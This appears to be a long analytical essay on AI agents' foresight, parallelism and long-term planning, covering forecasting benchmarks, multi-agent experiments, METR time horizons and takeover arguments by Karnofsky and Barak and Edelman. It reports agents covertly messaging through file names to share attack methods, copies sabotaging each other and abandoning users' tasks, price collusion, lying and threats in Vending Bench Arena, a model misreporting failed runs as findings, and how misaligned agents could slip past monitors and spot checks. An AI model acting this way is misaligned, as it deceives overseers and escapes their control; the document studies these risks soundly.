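p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, using one of their methods. At that correlation, both checkers would accept 9.8%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the figure only to 8.2%. Two checkers from the same family that each accepted 15% would do better, at 6.8%. So a more accurate checker is often more useful than an unrelated one.

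Adding more critics runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models from seven families provided only about two independent votes' worth of information. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states that if all the models fail together on a share β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Knowing how often *pairs* of models fail together isn't enough to work out β. For example, if three critics each miss half of all errors, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent critics would, then all three might miss the same quarter of the errors, or there might be no error that all three miss. Across 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, Chen found that β was 5.2%, more than twice what the pairwise figures predicted.

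These studies also give a rough idea of how large u might be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models got 9.5% of the questions wrong, and every model missed the same 1.6%, which is about 17% of the best model's errors. Chen's figures for a different group of 15 models imply shares of 20% on a hard set of questions and 43% on an easier mixture, although these rest on only 6 and 16 questions, respectively, that every model missed. An undetectable share of 30% is at least plausible.

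These estimates could be too high, because a model that can't find the right answer might still recognise a wrong one. They could also be too low, because the agent has to know which critic to believe. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best model alone. The models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and often outvoted the ones that were right.

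A check that doesn't rely on a model's beliefs avoids much of this. Running a program will reveal some bugs that every model missed, and the Lean proof checker in the Fermat project would reject a faulty step no matter how many agents found it convincing.

### AI forecasters and human experts

Foresight also requires predicting events outside one's own work, and AI systems have recently caught up with the best people at this. The questions in ForecastBench, one of the main tests, are about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. Some concern data such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Its measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1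 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

In October 2025, the best AI model trailed superforecasters on ForecastBench, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better), according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later projected that AI would match them in November 2026. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models, ranked above the superforecasters on market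 questions.

Not everyone accepts the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) points out that forecasters receive the current market price on market questions. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, none had clearly beaten that price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Matching the superforecasters on these questions may therefore take little more than copying the price sensibly.

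The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both problems by having people and AI bots answer the same questions in the same period, with the people's forecasts hidden from the bots. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered 99 shared questions, and each team's forecast was roughly the middle of its members' forecasts. A score below zero means that the bots were less accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, gives the scores for every season with such a comparison:

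| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

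Bots benefit less than people from pooling their forecasts because their errors are more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the usual formula, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts. For three people whose errors correlate at 0.2, the equivalent is about 2.1 independent forecasts.

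AI can match superforecasters on elections, yet coding agents expect to succeed 77% of the time and succeed only 22% of the time. This is partly because the best forecasting systems are specialised, and most are newer than those agents. They also answer a different sort of question. A planner needs to know what will happen if it does one thing rather than another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on them. The institute is now studying the problem with the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

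Forecasts of AI progress are another weak spot. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI has since proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters have underestimated AI in this way every year. An error that keeps going in the same direction is predictable, and an epistemically efficient forecaster would have corrected for it by now.

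### Fewer accidents and fewer warnings

Better foresight would prevent many accidents. An agent that looks for ways its actions could go wrong will make a backup before deleting anything and check that a target is simulated before attacking it. That check might have prevented some of the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real systems during security tests. If the agent is trying to do what its developers want, it will also tell them about risks they have missed.

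However, foresight helps an agent achieve any goal, including a harmful one. A misaligned agent can treat getting caught as a mistake to avoid, and test its plans on simulated overseers just as it tests them on simulated critics. If such an agent gives itself away in 2% of its tasks, somebody who watches 100 tasks has an 87% chance of seeing at least one slip. If the agent's checks remove 90% of the slips, that chance falls to 18%. These figures are 100% minus those for the 100-step plan, because the agent succeeds when it makes no slips, and the people watching then get no warning.

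Even when an agent isn't hiding anything, the errors that remain after it checks its own work are harder to find. Suppose its developers use a monitor built from the same model, and that model can't detect 30% of errors but catches 90% of the others on each check. The monitor would catch 63% of all errors in unchecked work. If the agent has already checked its work twice with the same model, the monitor catches only about 2% of the remaining errors, because 98% of them are ones it can't detect. The work contains far fewer errors than before, but a clean report from the monitor now gives very little evidence about whether any remain.

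Consistency can hide errors in a similar way. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If a model accepts both, it must be wrong about one, and an overseer can see this without knowing any arithmetic. If it accepts only "larger", it is just as wrong, but its answers are as consistent as correct ones would be. Models that have learned to treat such pairs consistently make nearly all their errors in this second way, which the test can't detect.

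Developers could recover some of the lost warnings by recording every error that an agent's internal checks catch, including those it fixes before anyone else sees the work. A rise in near misses could alert them before an accident. The record would have to come from software that the agent can't edit, since a misaligned agent with good foresight would expect people to read the record.

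## Parallelism, or working on many tasks at once

Checking every step of a plan takes time, but an agent that can start copies of itself can keep working while it checks. One copy can look for errors in the travel bookings while another writes to the speakers. People can't copy themselves, so the researcher who organised the workshop could not negotiate with a hotel and draft an invitation at the same time. Whenever the phone interrupted her, she needed a few minutes to find her place again.

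A single AI agent has a similar limit. Anthropic notes that one session of Claude Code, its programming agent, can only do one thing at a time, and that running several sessions gets around this. A main agent splits the job into subproblems, starts a subagent for each and monitors them. Besides collecting finished work, it has to notice when one subagent's findings affect another's task. If the subagent booking flights finds that a speaker can't arrive before noon, the main agent has to tell the subagent writing the programme.

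### Speed, copies, shared knowledge and coordination

When people say that an AI system could do the work of a thousand humans, they may mean that it thinks faster, that many copies of it run at once, that the copies share what they know, or that they work well together. A system can have some of these advantages without the others.

An agent that thinks ten times faster finishes all of its thinking sooner, even when each step depends on the one before. Ten copies at normal speed help only if parts of the work can be done at the same time. Neither shortens outside delays, such as a ten-week wait for an embassy to issue a visa.

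Copies of one model start with the same training, which saves the months that a company spends teaching new employees. But what a copy learns on the job stays with that copy until it tells the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of how well agents pool such knowledge. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but facts that only one agent knew should have decided the vote for the better one.

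Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. Each group collectively had the same facts, but either agents didn't mention the decisive ones or the other agents gave those facts too little weight.

Thinking alike can also make coordination harder. In one experiment, Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time and asked them to build a game together. Eighteen of them each created a branch in the shared code and gave it the same name.

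### Amdahl's law and the cost of coordination

Even perfectly coordinated workers can't speed up the parts of a project that have to happen in order. Suppose one worker would finish the project in one unit of time. Let p be the share of the work that n workers can divide equally among themselves. The divisible part then takes p/n and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the project goes faster by a factor of:

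S = 1/((1 − p) + p/n)

Under Amdahl's law, adding workers can never speed up a task by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work that can be done in parallel. The law is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about parallel computers in 1967.

| Workers | Speedup if 90% can be divided | If 99% | If 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
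| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| No limit | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

When 90% of the work can be divided, 100 workers are about 9.2 times as fast as one, and 1,000 workers are only about 9.9 times as fast. Finding a way to divide half of the remaining 10% would help much more, since 100 workers would then be about 17 times as fast as one. This is one reason Bostrom's collective superintelligence does best on tasks that are easy to divide.

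Amdahl's law treats coordination as free. In practice, workers have to keep track of each other, and 1,000 workers form 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. If each worker spends a share c of the original project time on every colleague, the project takes:

T = (1 − p) + p/n + c(n − 1)

Suppose a project would take one worker 1,000 hours, 99% of the work can be divided, and each worker spends only 36 seconds coordinating with each colleague over the whole project. With 1,000 workers, this coordination reduces the speedup from 91 times to 48 times. A team of about 315 would be fastest, with a speedup of 61 times, and adding more workers would slow the project down.

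Large teams therefore don't have everyone talk to everyone. If 999 helpers report only to a lead, there are only 999 connections, but the lead can become a bottleneck. If each helper asked one question that took two minutes to answer, the lead would need 33 hours to answer them all. A shared record of the project reduces this load, because workers can look up some of what they need without interrupting anyone.

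### Why formal mathematics suits large teams

The Prove2Me platform gave the Fermat agents such a record and also let them divide a larger share of the work. It kept each theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof, so once the agents had fixed a statement, one agent could use the theorem in later work while another was still proving it. In most projects, someone who needs a result has to wait for it. Anthropic reports that the agents proved 30,300 theorems and that the finished proof used 29,500 of them.

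*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each worked on its own virtual machine, because earlier runs on a single machine began running out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

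The team reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the original 11 days. It used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. This shows that such a project no longer needs a specialised platform. But the comparison is a poor measure of what the extra agents contributed, because they ran on a newer model and Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate milestones to aim for and 47 results that the first team had already proved.

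Much of the team's capacity seems to have gone unused. Together the 1,000 agents wrote roughly 70 million tokens an hour, about three times the first team's 23 million, though their team was at least ten times as large. Many agents were presumably waiting at any given moment for the lead, for Lean or for each other.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math completed a still larger project of this kind. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about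 100 mathematicians.

In both projects, people had already done most of the work of finding the proof, which is the hardest part to divide. The agents did have to solve some new problems. Axiom found 34 places where its proof had to depart notably from the published arguments, and the work produced a new result in group theory. But a team that doesn't yet know which theorems it needs can't hand them out on the first day, so we can't infer much from these speeds about how fast a similar team would discover a proof.

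### When more agents make things worse

The fairest comparison gives one agent and a team of agents the same total computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this by holding tools and token budgets constant. On financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate inquiries, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than single agents. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every type of team scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents. The models tested are more than a year old, but newer ones face the same trade-off, because the tokens a team uses for messages leave fewer for working on the problem.

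Searching software for security flaws is much easier to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and a set of 15 software projects, and compared them with agents that searched assigned parts of the code independently. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Per token, the group seems to have been three times as productive. However, about half of the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents weren't assigned to search. When Anthropic excluded these, the two methods looked comparable. The group probably benefited more from choosing where to search than from communicating.

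Agents have more trouble when they depend on each other's work. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy browser game. With two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the shared code fell steeply as the teams grew. The 80-agent Sonnet team proposed 876 changes and the 80-agent Opus team proposed 980, and both left most of them unresolved.

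Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but they did so by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and kept getting their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds that didn't suit humans. None of the agents had a sense of what people would enjoy, so adding more agents couldn't provide it.

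Naam (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026) doubts that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains in capability. The game and the planning tasks somewhat support this view. The mathematical projects are harder to reconcile with it, at least if finishing years of expected work in a few weeks counts as a dramatic gain. Better models may also narrow the gap, as the progress from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 5 suggests.

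Some of the difficulty may be common to all groups. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) discusses five classic ways that people with a shared goal get bad results even when each person acts sensibly. They include free riding, the overuse of common resources and the proliferation of rules. Anthropic has seen four of the five in its own teams of agents.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

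In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs might be able to overpower humanity through numbers alone, whereas many arguments for this risk assume that AI would be far more intelligent than we are. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it for a year. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

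If training takes C operations, each copy needs r operations per second, and a year has t seconds (about 3.2 × 10^7), then:

number of copies = C/(r × t)

For example, if training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 per second, the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought that if so many AIs with human-like skills were set on disempowering us, we would be in serious trouble even if none was cleverer than a capable person. They wouldn't need bodies at first, because they could earn money and get people to act for them.

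Training runs are still much smaller than this calculation requires. By public estimates, the largest runs of 2025 used less than 10^27 operations, enough to run fewer than 320,000 copies with the same amount of computation per copy. But the world now has far more AI chips than any one training run uses. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, that the computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly two billion if all the agents ran on models that need little computing power.

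So Karnofsky's number looks realistic, but his copies all belonged to whoever trained the model, whereas Li and Bye count the agents that the whole industry's new hardware could run. In practice, many companies would divide that hardware among many models. Li and Bye's agents also aren't all equivalent to human workers, because the abilities of current models are so uneven.

The population of AIs could grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power for running models by a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability, which together would increase the number of AIs 25-fold each year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures the hardware side and finds that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Starting from a million copies,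 a developer would reach 300 million in less than two years at the 25-fold rate and in almost four years at the 4.6-fold rate.

Those computers are currently busy, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A misaligned model that wanted millions of extra copies of itself would probably have to take the capacity from paying customers, who would complain. This obstacle would be smaller if the copies were already running as part of ordinary business, which is what the industry is building towards.

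Karnofsky's scenario also requires the copies to cooperate. Anthropic tested a case in which copies of a model had reasons not to. It gave three copies access to the same program and told each one to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling it about the others. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. They didn't cooperate, even though they were identical, because their instructions had given them different goals.

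This is some evidence that copies would not unite automatically, but the evidence is weaker for newer models. Most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, whereas copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. In several of those runs, they held a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them. This was a sensible way to end the conflict, but the agents replaced their instructions with an agreement among themselves.

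### One flaw, a thousand copies

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Groups of copies have a further weakness, because the copies usually share the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain situation makes an agent delete files it should keep. If 1,000 agents in that situation fail independently, about ten will delete files, and the developers will see the problem and fix it. If the agents all respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none of them delete files and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do so at once. The expected number of failures is the same, but in the second case the developers get no warning before all the agents fail.

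Anthropic saw a mild version of this when it asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

Anderson, a researcher at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks developers underestimate such correlated failures. Agents at an AI company may all work in the same codebase, so anything in it that causes one of them to misbehave could affect the rest (Anderson 2026, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). They wouldn't need a secret long-term goal or a prearranged signal, so evidence that a model has no stable goals of its own doesn't rule out a sudden failure across a large group.

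People can't read everything that such groups do. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, reports that its newest system peaks at around 1,000 code changes per second. At one minute per change, a human reviewer would need almost 17 hours to check one second's work at that peak. For Martin's team of 1,000 agents, one program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' actions separately.

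Spot checks by humans are a weak substitute. If people read one action in 10,000, chosen at random, and a harmful project involves 20 actions, they have a 0.2% chance of reading any of them. Even if they read one, they might see nothing wrong with it. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and gave these to subagents. A monitor that looked at each piece separately could easily have approved all of them, so a person or program has to examine how the pieces fit together.

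Copies may also cooperate when their developers want them to work separately. During a security test in 2026, OpenAI agents that had got stuck left each other messages in the file names of an internal system. They shared methods of attack, and at least one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI cleared this message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. Anderson cautions that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests, and that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

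Closing the channels between agents may not stop them from colluding. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by reading each other's prices on a public list and matching them to the penny.

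Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this behaviour, because a lone seller has nobody to collude with. Anderson found few tests of groups in system cards, the documents developers publish about new models' abilities and risks. The only ones were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests of group abilities for Claude Opus 5. In Vending Bench Arena, some versions of Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels.

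## Long-term planning and how much power it brings

An agent with a thousand copies of itself still has to decide what they should work on, and some of those decisions show results only years later. Mariven thinks a superagent would treat a date years away as concretely as today. Most people don't do this. The researcher who organised the workshop, for example, knows that her funding ends in three years, but she has put nothing in her calendar to prepare for it.

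A superagent in her position would work out what it will need when the money runs out and which of those things take longest to get. If the next grant requires joint results with partners abroad, and those results take two years, it has to start looking for partners at this year's workshop. It would also prepare for the funder to renew the grant, cut it or close the programme. And it would act now to keep its options open, perhaps by applying for a second grant that it may never need.

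An option is worth keeping open if it costs less than it saves on average. If k is the cost of the option, p the chance of needing it and L the loss it would prevent, the agent should pay whenever:

p × L > k

Suppose the researcher can reserve a second hall for a nonrefundable $200. If there is a 10% chance of losing the first hall, and a last-minute replacement would cost an extra $5,000, the reservation saves an average of $500 in replacement costs, even though the $200 will look wasted nine times out of ten.

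### Half a million ways a year can go

Preparing for every outcome quickly becomes hard. Suppose that each month a project can go well, badly or as expected. After two months there are nine possible histories, and after a year there are 3^12, or 531,441. Thinking about each one for a minute, without sleeping, would take a person 369 days, which is longer than the year being planned.

A planner can ignore most of these branches. If the order of good and bad months doesn't matter, the 531,441 histories reduce to 91 cases. The planner can also leave rare combinations for later. If each month goes as expected 90% of the time, the 289 branches with at most two surprises (1 + 24 + 264) cover 89% of the probability. Or the planner can look three months ahead in detail, which means 27 branches, and plan again every month.

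The planner also only has to choose what to do today. The second hall helps whenever the first becomes unavailable, whether because of a flood, a strike or a double booking, so the planner doesn't need to prepare for each of these separately.

An AI system could write out the whole tree. At 1,000 tokens per branch, this would take about 530 million tokens, less than a tenth of what the agents in the first Fermat project produced. But the tree could still be inaccurate. If there is a 5% chance each month of an event that isn't on the tree, the real course of events has a 54% chance of still being on it after one year and a 5% chance after five.

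### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of how well AI handles longer work is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

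For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and p is the agent's chance of success, the curve is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

METR estimates α and β from the model's results. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

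A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on an earlier version of the test. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

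The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. The professionals start each task with no background on it, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time.

### From five hours to a working week

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, the longest in that update. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023.

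That month the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that by March she already thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had so few tasks that were hard enough. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

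METR published a new version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. If that tenfold yearly increase continued, models would get from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

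The models did less well at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to grade philosophical arguments and to design new tests of AI systems, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models graded the arguments less well than people did and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The models are still weak at designing tests but are improving. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Perhaps a design can barely pass without being one that METR would want to use.

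The weakness probably comes from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, so it needs a clear and fairly quick signal of success. A computer can check a program or a proof at once, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

### How much the trend can tell us

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from which systems had solved it, then compared this difficulty with the time the task takes humans.

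The line was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly any harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curve was also better than the standard one at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to.

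They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same trend. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, horizons will rise sharply even if AI improves at its usual pace. If they are much harder, horizons will seem to stall.

The human times are uncertain too. In its January version, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. This uncertainty makes any single horizon less trustworthy than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the human times are wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17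 hours or 92.

### Real work at Epoch AI and OpenAI

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models some of its own regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision if a human employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest leading models, met the standard.

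GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch's staff caught the mistake when they graded the work. An agent that had planned its next year of research around the finding could have wasted most of the year.

OpenAI has found a similar gap. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures discredit extrapolations from METR's chart. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

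Naam derives his METR-style horizons from scores on a general index of AI capabilities, so the exact ratios depend on that conversion. But Epoch's results show a gap in the same direction. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, so progress on real work isn't necessarily slow despite the gap.

### Why a week of work is not a plan for several years

A time horizon measures how much work a task takes, not the delay between a decision and its consequences. A manager might decide in ten minutes to enter a new market and find out five years later whether this was wise. The Fermat project was expected to take years of work, but every step could be checked immediately. An AI system could therefore become excellent at huge projects with immediate feedback and still be mediocre at quick decisions with distant consequences.

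Carrying out a three-year plan also takes more than the ability to complete 150 one-week tasks in a row, because someone has to decide which tasks to do. METR makes a similar distinction, and would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task. Errors can compound over many steps, but a plan can also fail when the agent completes every task perfectly, if they were the wrong tasks.

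METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that last for years depend on colleagues, customers and rivals who change their minds. It's also unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, since the AI might have to do the whole project alone or might get a manager's comments every week, as a human employee would.

An AI system can practise a one-week task thousands of times in training, but nobody can run a five-year plan thousands of times in the real world to see which attempts succeed.

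### Barak and Edelman's argument

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that even a brilliant planner might gain little from planning far ahead. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass today's humans in many fields, and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. They call a goal long-term if it requires planning on a scale similar to taking over the world, in time span, complexity and number of other agents. Leading a company through the next decade is a long-term goal in this sense, while designing a bridge is a short-term one because engineers can evaluate the design before anyone builds it.

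An AI that tried to take control would have to defeat the humans of its own time, who would have powerful AIs with short-term goals to help them. Barak and Edelman conclude that the existence of a powerful long-term AI isn't enough for humans to lose control. In several key fields, AIs with long-term goals would also have to be far more useful than any AI without them. They doubt this for several reasons:

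1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the more uncertain the result, until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
2. Extra intelligence therefore brings less and less advantage as the horizon grows.
3. People may be able to take the useful parts of a long-term AI and leave out its goals. They could also have it explain its plans, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding one.
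4. Long-term training is difficult. If each step might lead to a dead end, the chance of a useful training signal falls exponentially with the number of steps.
5. Developers will therefore train some powerful AIs on short-term objectives.
6. Such training won't reliably produce a long-term goal unless the goal helps the AI to meet its short-term objectives.

Barak and Edelman illustrate the last point with an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low reward, and then earn high rewards by repeatedly passing that test. They think it wouldn't, because its training rewarded each task separately rather than the total across tasks.

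The first two premises are easiest to see with the weather. Small errors in our picture of today's atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose an error of size ε doubles every d months, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size Δ. The forecaster can then see ahead for:

T = d × log₂(Δ/ε)

If errors in a company's model of its industry double every two months, a rival whose model is 1,000 times as accurate can predict about 20 months further ahead. Making the model another 1,000 times as accurate adds only another 20 months. The returns therefore diminish, although a 20-month lead could still be decisive in business or war.

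A more serious problem with moving from prediction to planning is that long-term success doesn't always require long-range prediction. A sailor can't predict the waves but can still reach port by correcting the course along the way. Small advantages can also add up to a large one. Suppose two firms compete afresh every month, and one wins 60% of the months because it reacts better to events. After five years, there is a more than 90% chance that it has won more months than its rival, even if it never looked more than a month ahead.

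Barak and Edelman could reasonably reply that humans with short-term AIs would react just as well. The question then becomes whether keeping humans in charge slows the team down or makes its decisions worse.

### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman explore this question with a thought experiment about two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. In the first firm, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can understand the reason, make the decision and later see whether market share rose.

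Barak and Edelman think the AI chief executive would need strategies that nobody could explain in this way to do much better. They compare these to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which may be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies, and which helps only if the player follows the strategy to the end. The firm's board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in a world as unpredictable as ours, and doubt that a sensible board would accept them.

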